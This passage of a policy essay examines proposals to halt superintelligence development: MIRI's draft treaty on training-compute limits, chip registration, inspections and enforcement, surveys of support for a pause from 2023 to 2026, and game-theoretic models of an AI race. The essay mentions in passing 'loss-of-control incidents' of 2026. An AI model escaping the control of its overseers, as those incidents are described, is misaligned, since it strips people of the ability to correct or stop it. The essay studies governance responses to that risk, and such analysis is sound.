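The statement's proposed prohibition is much more demanding than the 2023 letter's pause because it has no end date, but it is also narrower, since companies could still train larger models that fall short of superintelligence. The two conditions for lifting it are independent, so a public majority could keep the ban in place after scientists were satisfied. The statement doesn't specify how anyone would measure either condition, who would enforce the ban, or what a country should do if others refused to join. Its brevity probably helped attract signatories as different as Wozniak and Bannon. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty a month later to describe what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

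### Limits on training

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two governments would form its executive council, which could later admit others. A technical body would run the inspections. Scher and colleagues present the numbers in the draft as their best guesses.

The proposed treaty would limit training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. Its proponents would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers could freely do runs of up to 10²² operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal, though the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such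 as self-driving cars and medical technology. People could keep using existing models but could not train one further with more than 10²³ operations.

The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's and lower than what leading companies were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because better algorithms will let a training run of any given size produce a more capable model. They cite as a precedent the 1922 naval treaty, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships they already had.

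### Registering and watching the chips

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would give the technical body a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own their chips and could run existing models on them.

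Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two limits, and when the authorities should have found each one.

| Chips in the cluster (H100 or equivalent) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
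| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For clusters of up to 10,000 chips, the target is set at about the time a run started on the first day would cross the upper limit. A run on just 16 chips would take two years to cross it, which is why the draft exempts smaller collections. The two-year target for the smallest clusters is hard to reconcile with the treaty's 120-day deadline for all clusters, and two years seems more realistic.

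New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate memory production. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility. China's growing chip industry and Taiwan's disputed status complicate this. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for nuclear material.

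Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether it matched. Training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent companies from training models but still let them serve customers. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Scher and colleagues think checks built into the chips could eventually replace many inspectors, but that secure ones would take two to five years to develop.

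### Limits on research

The draft would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improving AI chips, and spreading a training run across computers in different places. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

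To enforce these limits, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

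Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. Such controls are therefore possible, but AI researchers already publish much of their work and share it across borders, so controls on AI research would have to begin after much of the knowledge had spread.

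### Countries that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to follow if the United States and China agree. Members could buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision, while countries outside would get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. Yudkowsky argued for airstrikes on illegal data centres in his 2023 TIME article. The draft treaty would require a country making such an attack to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the threat was gone, and not use the attack to seize territory.

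Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a target that had never joined would have made no such promise. Against a nuclear power, the draft carries the same danger of war that critics saw in Yudkowsky's article. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they think a single breach could be fatal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left it to build its own. Scher and colleagues do not think the world would survive a comparable exception for superintelligence, as it has survived these.

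A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. These withdrawal terms are stricter than those of earlier arms treaties. They might discourage countries from joining, since leaving would mean giving up their chip industry.

### When the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over many years, agreement among experts about which methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the halt. One globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously.

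The treaty's text does not contain these conditions. It has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years, and the executive council can amend it only by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore prolong the halt after the other was satisfied. This protects the treaty from governments that lose patience, but it also supports Matthew Barnett's fear, expressed in the 2023 forum debate, that nobody could control how long a halt lasted.

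Some people hope that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues think this might work but should not be relied on, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones may not be safe to use. They also concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a rival proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would pause only once AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable. Governments that are not yet worried might find this easier to sign, because they would give up nothing immediately. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. If developers had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors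 would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones. The conditional treaty relies on tests of danger, as the companies' own policies do, but government institutes would judge the results.

### Hidden training runs

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is very hard to hide, because it uses as much power as a small city and satellites can see its transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find small clusters, the authorities would depend on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, whom treaty members would have to protect and offer asylum.

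These methods work better against companies than against a government that wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone could not account for every chip. In a talk that summer, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to check compliance, particularly to tell harmless AI activity from dangerous activity. The draft would also let governments limit foreign inspectors' access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres.

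The limit on training leaves some room for error. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, but on the same assumptions it would need more than three years for a run 100 times larger. A secret project on the scale of the big companies would therefore need far more chips, staff and electricity, each of which would make it more likely to be discovered.

However, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for an inspection at short notice, but the executive council would have to approve it by consensus, and those two countries would be its only members at first. A refusal would look like an admission, and both countries would keep their own spies and satellites. But each government would then have to decide what to do about the other on suspicion alone, as it would without a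 treaty.

A country might also break the treaty openly. With 100,000 chips, it could in principle complete a training run a hundred times over the limit in less than two weeks, leaving little time for sanctions. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they thought the benefits of existing AI were worth the shorter warning, given strong inspections and the will to enforce them. They also suggest that the two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

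### When less computing power is enough

The limits would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it in about a week on 16 undeclared chips, without permission. Progress can also come in jumps, and they estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

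The technical body could lower the limits each year, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues regard this as wrong and possibly unworkable, so they want to slow the research itself. A halt of several decades therefore depends at least as much on the research ban as on controlling chips, and the ban is much harder to check. Satellites and electricity meters might not detect a few people working on a new approach with common hardware.

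If the ban only halved the rate of progress, so that the computation needed fell to a third every two years, the same model would come under the lower limit after about eight years. That delay would be valuable, though shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues think alignment might need. The treaty seems much more reliable for gaining five or ten years than for gaining fifty.

A related problem is that the draft lets people keep using existing models on the assumption, made in August 2025, that these models could do little to advance superintelligence. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its newest model could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues had warned that supervision would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if models with that ability existed before the treaty took effect.

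### The power of the enforcers

In 2023, Nora Belrose and others feared that enforcing a global pause would lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tools in their draft, including centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could control an obedient superintelligence, which might give them unrivalled power. They also propose to keep the new authorities narrow and open to scrutiny.

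Their comparison is persuasive for people who expect superintelligence soon, but weaker for those who doubt anyone is close to building it, since they would see new surveillance in return for protection from a distant danger. But the draft involves much less surveillance than the police state Barnett imagined and would leave most computer owners alone, at least while training needs large numbers of specialised chips.

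The distribution of power between countries is a more immediate problem. The executive council would judge whether a member had broken the rules and whether an attack had been justified. Because it acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself, a protection smaller countries would lack. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of who leads in AI, and a treaty that either country disliked would probably never start. It is still far from the democratic control that PauseAI wants. A government outside the council might reasonably object to opening its laboratories to the two countries that created most of the danger.

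### What the test ban could cover

The nuclear test ban of 1963 shows how verification can determine what a treaty covers. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because these were difficult to detect. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, which slowed the development of the largest warheads but let smaller tests continue.

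A large training run resembles a nuclear test in the atmosphere, because its data centre is visible from far away. Research on algorithms is harder to detect, like an underground test. If negotiators followed the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed underground tests, they would limit the largest training runs first and leave research alone. Governments could agree to this much sooner than to MIRI's full draft, because neither side would have to trust the other about activity it could not see.

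However, the superpowers could accept a partial test ban because one more underground explosion would not have decided the Cold War. Companies barred from large training runs would probably put more effort into improving algorithms, which would make the limit on training runs less effective every year. A treaty that allows such research could be acceptable to people who mainly want several more years for safety research, but not to those who think that one superintelligence could kill everybody.

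Scher and colleagues describe a route that also starts with what is easiest to see. The United States and China would first make limited declarations about their chips and begin research on verification. They would then set up secure communications and tell each other about their data centres and largest training runs, and would negotiate the limits only after that. The drawback of starting slowly is that more chips would spread and governments would have time to build secret facilities before inspections began.

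## How many want a pause: surveys from 2023 to 2026

Signatures show who supports a pause, but not what share of any group supports one. The counter on the 2023 pause letter passed 31,000, but nobody knows how many people read the letter and declined to sign. To estimate a share, researchers have to ask the same question of a whole group or a fair sample of it, including people who never sign open letters.

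A survey's wording matters as much as its sample, because people who want slower progress, a global pause or a unilateral pause can all sound like supporters of a pause. A survey would hide the main disagreement if it grouped David Manheim, who wanted only a global pause, with someone who wanted America to pause alone.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the largest of these surveys in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. It asked what speed of worldwide AI progress over the following five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that about 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per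 cent faster. Only about 5 per cent wanted much slower progress, while 16 per cent wanted much faster progress.

AI Impacts told respondents to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". This removes the usual objection to stopping alone, which is that whoever stops falls behind. Even so, slightly more researchers preferred to speed up than to slow down. The question did not include a complete stop as an option or cover what a single company or country should do.

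Extinction was not the main fear of most of these researchers. About 55 per cent attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 73 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, so many worried about misuse without wanting slower progress.

The response rate was 15 per cent, so the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts checked for this and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. That makes bias by traits such as seniority or country less likely, but it doesn't rule out that people with strong opinions about AI risk were more likely to answer.

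AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper describes the results as expectations about the pace of AI progress and the effects of advanced AI. Researchers can expect AI to arrive sooner without wanting to slow it down. They also answered well before the incidents and laboratory pauses of 2026.

Other surveys give higher figures, but their questions differ. Tech Brew (2025) reported one in which four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent said it should. The four in ten could easily include people who are happy with the current speed.

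The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 40 per cent would be nearly ten points either way.

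In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same survey. If so, more than a tenth of respondents wanted a stop, and the two reports would differ only because just one of them counted those people.

The figures are 35 per cent in 2023 and over half in 2026. Support may well have risen, but the samples and questions differ too much to establish that from these figures.

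### People who work on AI risk

The best figure for specialists in AI risk comes from a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that over 60 per cent, or roughly 75 people, agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Support was this high even though most of the researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years. Most also thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed in time.

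AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worried about AI write. It offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible reply. Because the invitation was open, the response rate can't be calculated, and people who read those forums had seen a lot of argument about pausing. The sample did include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 per cent of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

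The statement also combines two policies. A researcher who wanted training runs to grow half as fast could agree with it, and so could one who wanted to shut down every large data centre. Nor does the statement specify who would pause. When AE Studio tried to predict people's answers from their personalities and moral values, the most useful predictor was how much they valued individual liberty. AE Studio suggested asking how researchers would react to a pause enforced by governments, which matters because a global pause would need enforcement.

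The effective altruism community is broader than the group of people who fear extinction from AI. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 people active in the community, who generally rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises how about 1,850 respondents to the community's own 2024 survey ranked causes and wanted to divide resources. Ranking AI risk highly doesn't imply support for a pause, since Nora Belrose and Holly Elmore both cared about AI risk but drew opposite conclusions about pausing.

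Only one poll let people vote separately on a global pause and a unilateral pause. In August 2025, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* listed about twenty policies on LessWrong, from subsidising superintelligence to never building artificial general intelligence, and readers voted to agree or disagree with each. About 30 people took part. A global pause now had the strongest support. Readers also strongly supported making progress very slow, and pausing after a major disaster or if AI began to greatly speed up AI research. Support for one country pausing now alone was near zero, and readers strongly opposed never building artificial general intelligence.

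Some voters probably wanted a unilateral pause even though its score was near zero, because LessWrong displays agreement minus disagreement and the two can cancel out. Readers could agree with as many policies as they liked, so the difference between the two scores suggests that a good number of the voters who wanted a global pause did not want one country to go first. The voters were 30 volunteers on one website, so this is only a hint about the wider community.

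A similar poll on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 39 votes, but asked people to choose one point on a scale. About 26 per cent chose to pause now in some form, another 21 per cent would pause after a particular event or threshold, and 13 per cent never wanted artificial general intelligence built. The scale placed a unilateral pause one step beyond a global one, treating it as a stronger version of the same opinion, and the published summary combined the two. That ordering doesn't fit someone like Carl Shulman, who supports international agreements but opposes an American slowdown without one.

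### Laboratory staff and the conditional pledge

Nobody appears to have published a survey showing what share of AI lab staff want a pause. More than 1,200 of them signed the July 2026 letter, but it did not ask for a pause.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about what to do, and some thought that certain remedies might be worse than the problem. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. The interviews are evidence that people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but 25 are too few to estimate percentages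 for thousands of employees.

A May 2026 LessWrong post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposes asking employees directly and then giving them a way to act together. Its author suspects that many researchers keep doing work that worries them because they feel unable to change anything alone. A recent moratorium on "mirror life" inspired the proposal. Synthetic biologists voluntarily halted research they had pioneered because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

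Under the proposal, an anonymous survey would first ask staff whether they would sign any version of a pledge, and what would stop them. If enough were willing, a secure website would collect signatures. Each person would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier laboratory signed. The proposal does not set K or N. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

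Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would keep the names secret unless the condition was met. Until then, it would publish only the number of signatures at each laboratory, without naming the laboratories. Staff could see when the condition was close and make plans. Once it was met, they could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

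Suppose N is 50 and K is three. The pledge would need at least 350 signatures, 50 from each of the seven laboratories. If six laboratories had 300 signatures each and the seventh had 49, nobody would have to stop until one more person at the seventh signed. Then all 1,850 signers would stop capability work for three months. Because nobody has to go first, signers need not fear handing the lead to a careless competitor among the listed laboratories.

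The same rule gives the least willing laboratory a veto. Chinese staff might face government scrutiny as well as lose their jobs, and the author asks whether a version without them would still be worthwhile. A low N would make the condition easier to meet, but 50 absences might hardly slow a company with thousands of employees. The effect depends heavily on who signs, since MIRI estimates that only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier work. If the most safety-minded staff signed, their less worried colleagues would continue without them.

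The author also admits to having no real answer to some practical problems. The website would have to verify someone's job without alerting their employer. Foreign staff on some American work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if dismissed, and other staff could not afford months without pay. One commenter wondered whether progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that laboratories are generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that staff might be losing this influence.

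If the website existed, its totals would be better evidence than an opinion poll, because signing would commit people to a sacrifice. The author argues that even a failed pledge would show that governments can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. A low total would be ambiguous, though, because a researcher might badly want a pause but not sign for fear of deportation. The totals would also leave out people who would stop regardless of what their colleagues did, because they can resign without a pledge.

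### The general public and the question of rivals

Polls of the public have larger samples and show more support for slowing down than the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026. In that poll, 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 per cent said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

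The same poll asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Seventy-three per cent chose safe development and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. This doesn't show that Americans would accept falling behind, because respondents could choose safe development while assuming that the country would keep its lead.

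The polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that 45 to 51 per cent of people in each country thought AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted work on more powerful models to continue. Among Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44 per cent supported a pause and 40 per cent opposed it. On a separate question, nearly half of these voters said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

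The two groups could be entirely different people, because 44 per cent and nearly half add up to less than 100 per cent. The figures therefore don't show that support for a pause disappears when somebody mentions foreign competition.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey of 111 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group. For 61 per cent, the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. That seems to mean they thought American leadership was no longer worth the risk, which is not the same as asking for a halt. They answered before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, which the survey's lead author thought would have influenced the results.

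The table sorts the main results by the opinion they measure. "No figure" means that the reported results don't give one.

| Survey | Slower progress | Global pause | Own side stops first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | About 35% for slower, 38% for faster | No figure | No figure |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers, 2024 | Over 60%, combined with support for a pause | No separate figure | No figure |
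| *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, 2025 | Strong support | Strongest support of any policy | Near zero |
| Cybernews, AI researchers, October 2026 (Playtech) | Almost 40% | No figure | No figure |
| Reuters/Ipsos, American public, September 2026 (The Straits Times) | 55% | No figure | No figure |
| Public First, six countries, September 2026 (Irtafax) | No figure | 45–51% for a pause, without specifying who joins | No figure |

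Apart from the small LessWrong poll, none of these surveys gives separate results for a global pause and a unilateral one. A pollster could measure the difference by randomly asking half of a sample about an American pause that China had agreed to join, and the other half about one that China had refused to join. Comparing their answers would show how much support depends on China joining. The difference would probably be large among people worried about extinction, but that guess is based on what a few dozen of them have written and on about 30 votes.

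## What stopping alone costs: models of the race and measured leads

Two people who fear extinction from AI equally can still disagree about a unilateral pause, because they make different guesses about how far the side that pauses would fall behind and how much danger the pause would remove. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of the race to compare these two effects. The models are too simple to forecast anything, but they show which beliefs support which policy.

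### A worked example

Imagine two equally capable countries that both want to build superintelligence first. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, either to race or to pause for safety work and continue later. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, a country whose rival wins safely gets 0, and a catastrophe gives both countries −C. The winner's system causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time if the winner raced, and never if it paused. Countries that make the same choice each win half the time, but a country that races against a pausing rival wins 80 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to fit a model of rivalry between states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026).

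If both countries pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If both race, each has a 42.5 per cent chance of winning safely (half of 85 per cent), and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whoever wins. If only one races, it has a 68 per cent chance of winning safely, the pauser has a 20 per cent chance, and both face a 12 per cent chance that the racer causes a catastrophe.

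| One country's situation | Payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 4 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.68 − 0.12C | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.52 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.2 − 0.12C | 0.08 | −0.28 | −1.00 |

When C is below 1.5, meaning that a catastrophe is less than one and a half times as bad as a safe win is good, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer a mutual pause, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each country wants to pause if the other will and to race if the other won't, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. When C is above 7.5, each country should pause even if it is sure that the other will race.

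The two thresholds are far apart because pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe much less when the rival is racing. If the rival has paused, a country that also pauses gives up 18 points of its chance of a safe win and removes a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the rival is racing, a country that pauses gives up 22.5 points and only lowers the risk from 15 to 12 per cent.

A government that mainly values power over its rival might put C at 1 or 2. Someone who counts the deaths of everyone alive would put it far above 7.5, and on these numbers would want their country to stop alone. But small changes in the assumptions change both thresholds greatly.

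| Change to the example | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | C above 1.5 | C above 7.5 |
| A racer beats a pauser 60% of the time | C above 0.1 | C above 0.4 |
| A racer beats a pauser 95% of the time | C above 2.2 | C above 50 |
| Racing causes a catastrophe 5% of the time | C above 6.5 | C above 27.5 |
| Racing causes a catastrophe 30% of the time | C above 0.25 | C above 2.5 |
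| Losing to a safe rival is worth 0.3 | C above 0.75 | C above 4.95 |

Whether pausing alone is justified depends mostly on how much of a speed advantage racing gives. A short pause that hardly affects who wins is easy to justify, but only an enormous fear of catastrophe could justify one that almost guarantees losing.

The example also assumes that both countries are equally dangerous when they race. Suppose instead that a careful developer would cause a catastrophe 5 per cent of the time and its careless rival 25 per cent. If both race, the overall risk is 15 per cent. If the careful developer stops, the rival wins 80 per cent of the time and the overall risk rises to 20 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, stopping alone raises the overall risk whenever the careful developer's risk is less than 60 per cent of its rival's. In that case, a larger C weakens the case for stopping.

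This example illustrates the main worry about a unilateral pause with numbers. Rob Bensinger replied in 2023 that it hardly matters who finishes first, which implies that the careful developer's risk is almost as high as the careless one's. If he is right, stopping alone lowers the overall risk a little. We can't tell from the example whether he is right, and it leaves out the possibility that a rival would see the pause and follow.

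### How much caution a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the model on which most later ones build. Carl Shulman later told PauseAI's supporters that an American slowdown without a lasting agreement would do harm. In the model, each team chooses any safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

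If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 with the same lead. A leader can therefore be more cautious when its lead is larger, which is the idea behind what Scott Alexander called a surgical pause.

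More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 per cent with five when capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This supports Zach Stein-Perlman's worry that a leader's pause could let new competitors reach the front.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, or everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions. The teams in the model cannot make an agreement, so they have no use for information that shows whether somebody is breaking one. The result therefore doesn't show that inspection would make a treaty more dangerous.

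The model also cannot represent the people this debate is about, who would much rather lose the race than die. It assigns disaster a payoff of 0, which is never lower than the payoff for losing to the most hated rival.

### Whether the size of the catastrophe matters

Roussel and colleagues remove that limit by allowing a catastrophe to be worse than any defeat. They describe four kinds of outcome. In "Preemption" both states race, in "Trust" each will pause only if it expects the other to, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. These three correspond to the low, middle and high values of C in the worked example. The fourth, "Subversion", arises when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

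Suppose that in the worked example the stronger country wins 80 per cent of the time if both make the same choice, and half the time if it pauses while the weaker one races. By the paper's formulas, pausing is then the leader's best choice, whatever its rival does, once C exceeds 2.4. Between equals, the threshold is 7.5. If C is between 2.4 and 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage. Above 3, the laggard does better to pause as well. A unilateral pause is therefore much easier to justify for a clear leader than for a country in a close race, and the leader's rival may join it.

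This happens in the model because the laggard fears a catastrophe as much as the leader does. A laggard that thought the danger was exaggerated would keep racing.

Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also lowers the threshold for stopping alone, because a head start is less likely to decide the race if nobody knows which approach will work. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, Roussel and colleagues calculate that doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold from about 8.9 to 2.2.

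The paper's 15 per cent risk is a rough judgement. It draws on surveys in which, for example, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Those surveys were about advanced AI in general, not about the extra risk from racing, and no survey supports the assumption that a pausing winner is perfectly safe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, citing the open letters, opinion polls, the summit at Bletchley and the new AI safety institutes. But funding an institute does not show that a government would give up a lead, and they concede that a moratorium serves a state's interest only in limited circumstances at present. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, is the Future of Life Institute's executive director, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Its mathematics does show, contrary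 to a common claim, that a state that cares only about itself can still rationally stop, and that whether it should depends partly on the size of the catastrophe it fears.

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In this model, first circulated in December 2025, two countries have been racing for some time and each must decide whether to deploy its system before the other does. The country that deploys pays for its investment, and it wins the prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer the same loss. This loss therefore cancels out when a country compares deploying with letting its rival deploy.

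Suppose the investment costs 1, the system is safe 80 per cent of the time and the winner takes the whole prize. Each country prefers to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, because 80 per cent of 1.25 equals the investment. If a catastrophe costs 20, a country expects to gain from deploying only when the prize exceeds 6.25. Between 1.25 and 6.25, it expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a catastrophe costs 100, the upper end rises to 26.25 but the lower end stays at 1.25, so the greater danger makes the race irrational for a wider range of prizes without slowing it.

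The incentive to race is stronger if each country believes its own system is the safer one. Suppose a country thinks its system is 85 per cent safe and its rival's 75 per cent, with a catastrophe again counted as a loss of 20. It would then deploy first even if AI were worth nothing to it, to prevent the rival from doing so. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium". It grows with the fear of catastrophe, so the most worried people may have the most reason to race.

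Tan's cancellation assumes that if one country holds back, the other deploys at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster. Many supporters of a pause would reject that assumption. If holding back delays the first deployment, and the rival uses the time to make its system safer, the two losses differ and no longer cancel. In the worked example, stopping alone lowers the risk only from 15 to 12 per cent, but that is enough to make C matter. The main disagreement between the two papers is therefore over whether one side can reduce the shared danger by stopping. Stopping alone seems more likely to reduce it years before anybody has a dangerous system than in the last weeks of a close race, which is the situation Tan describes.

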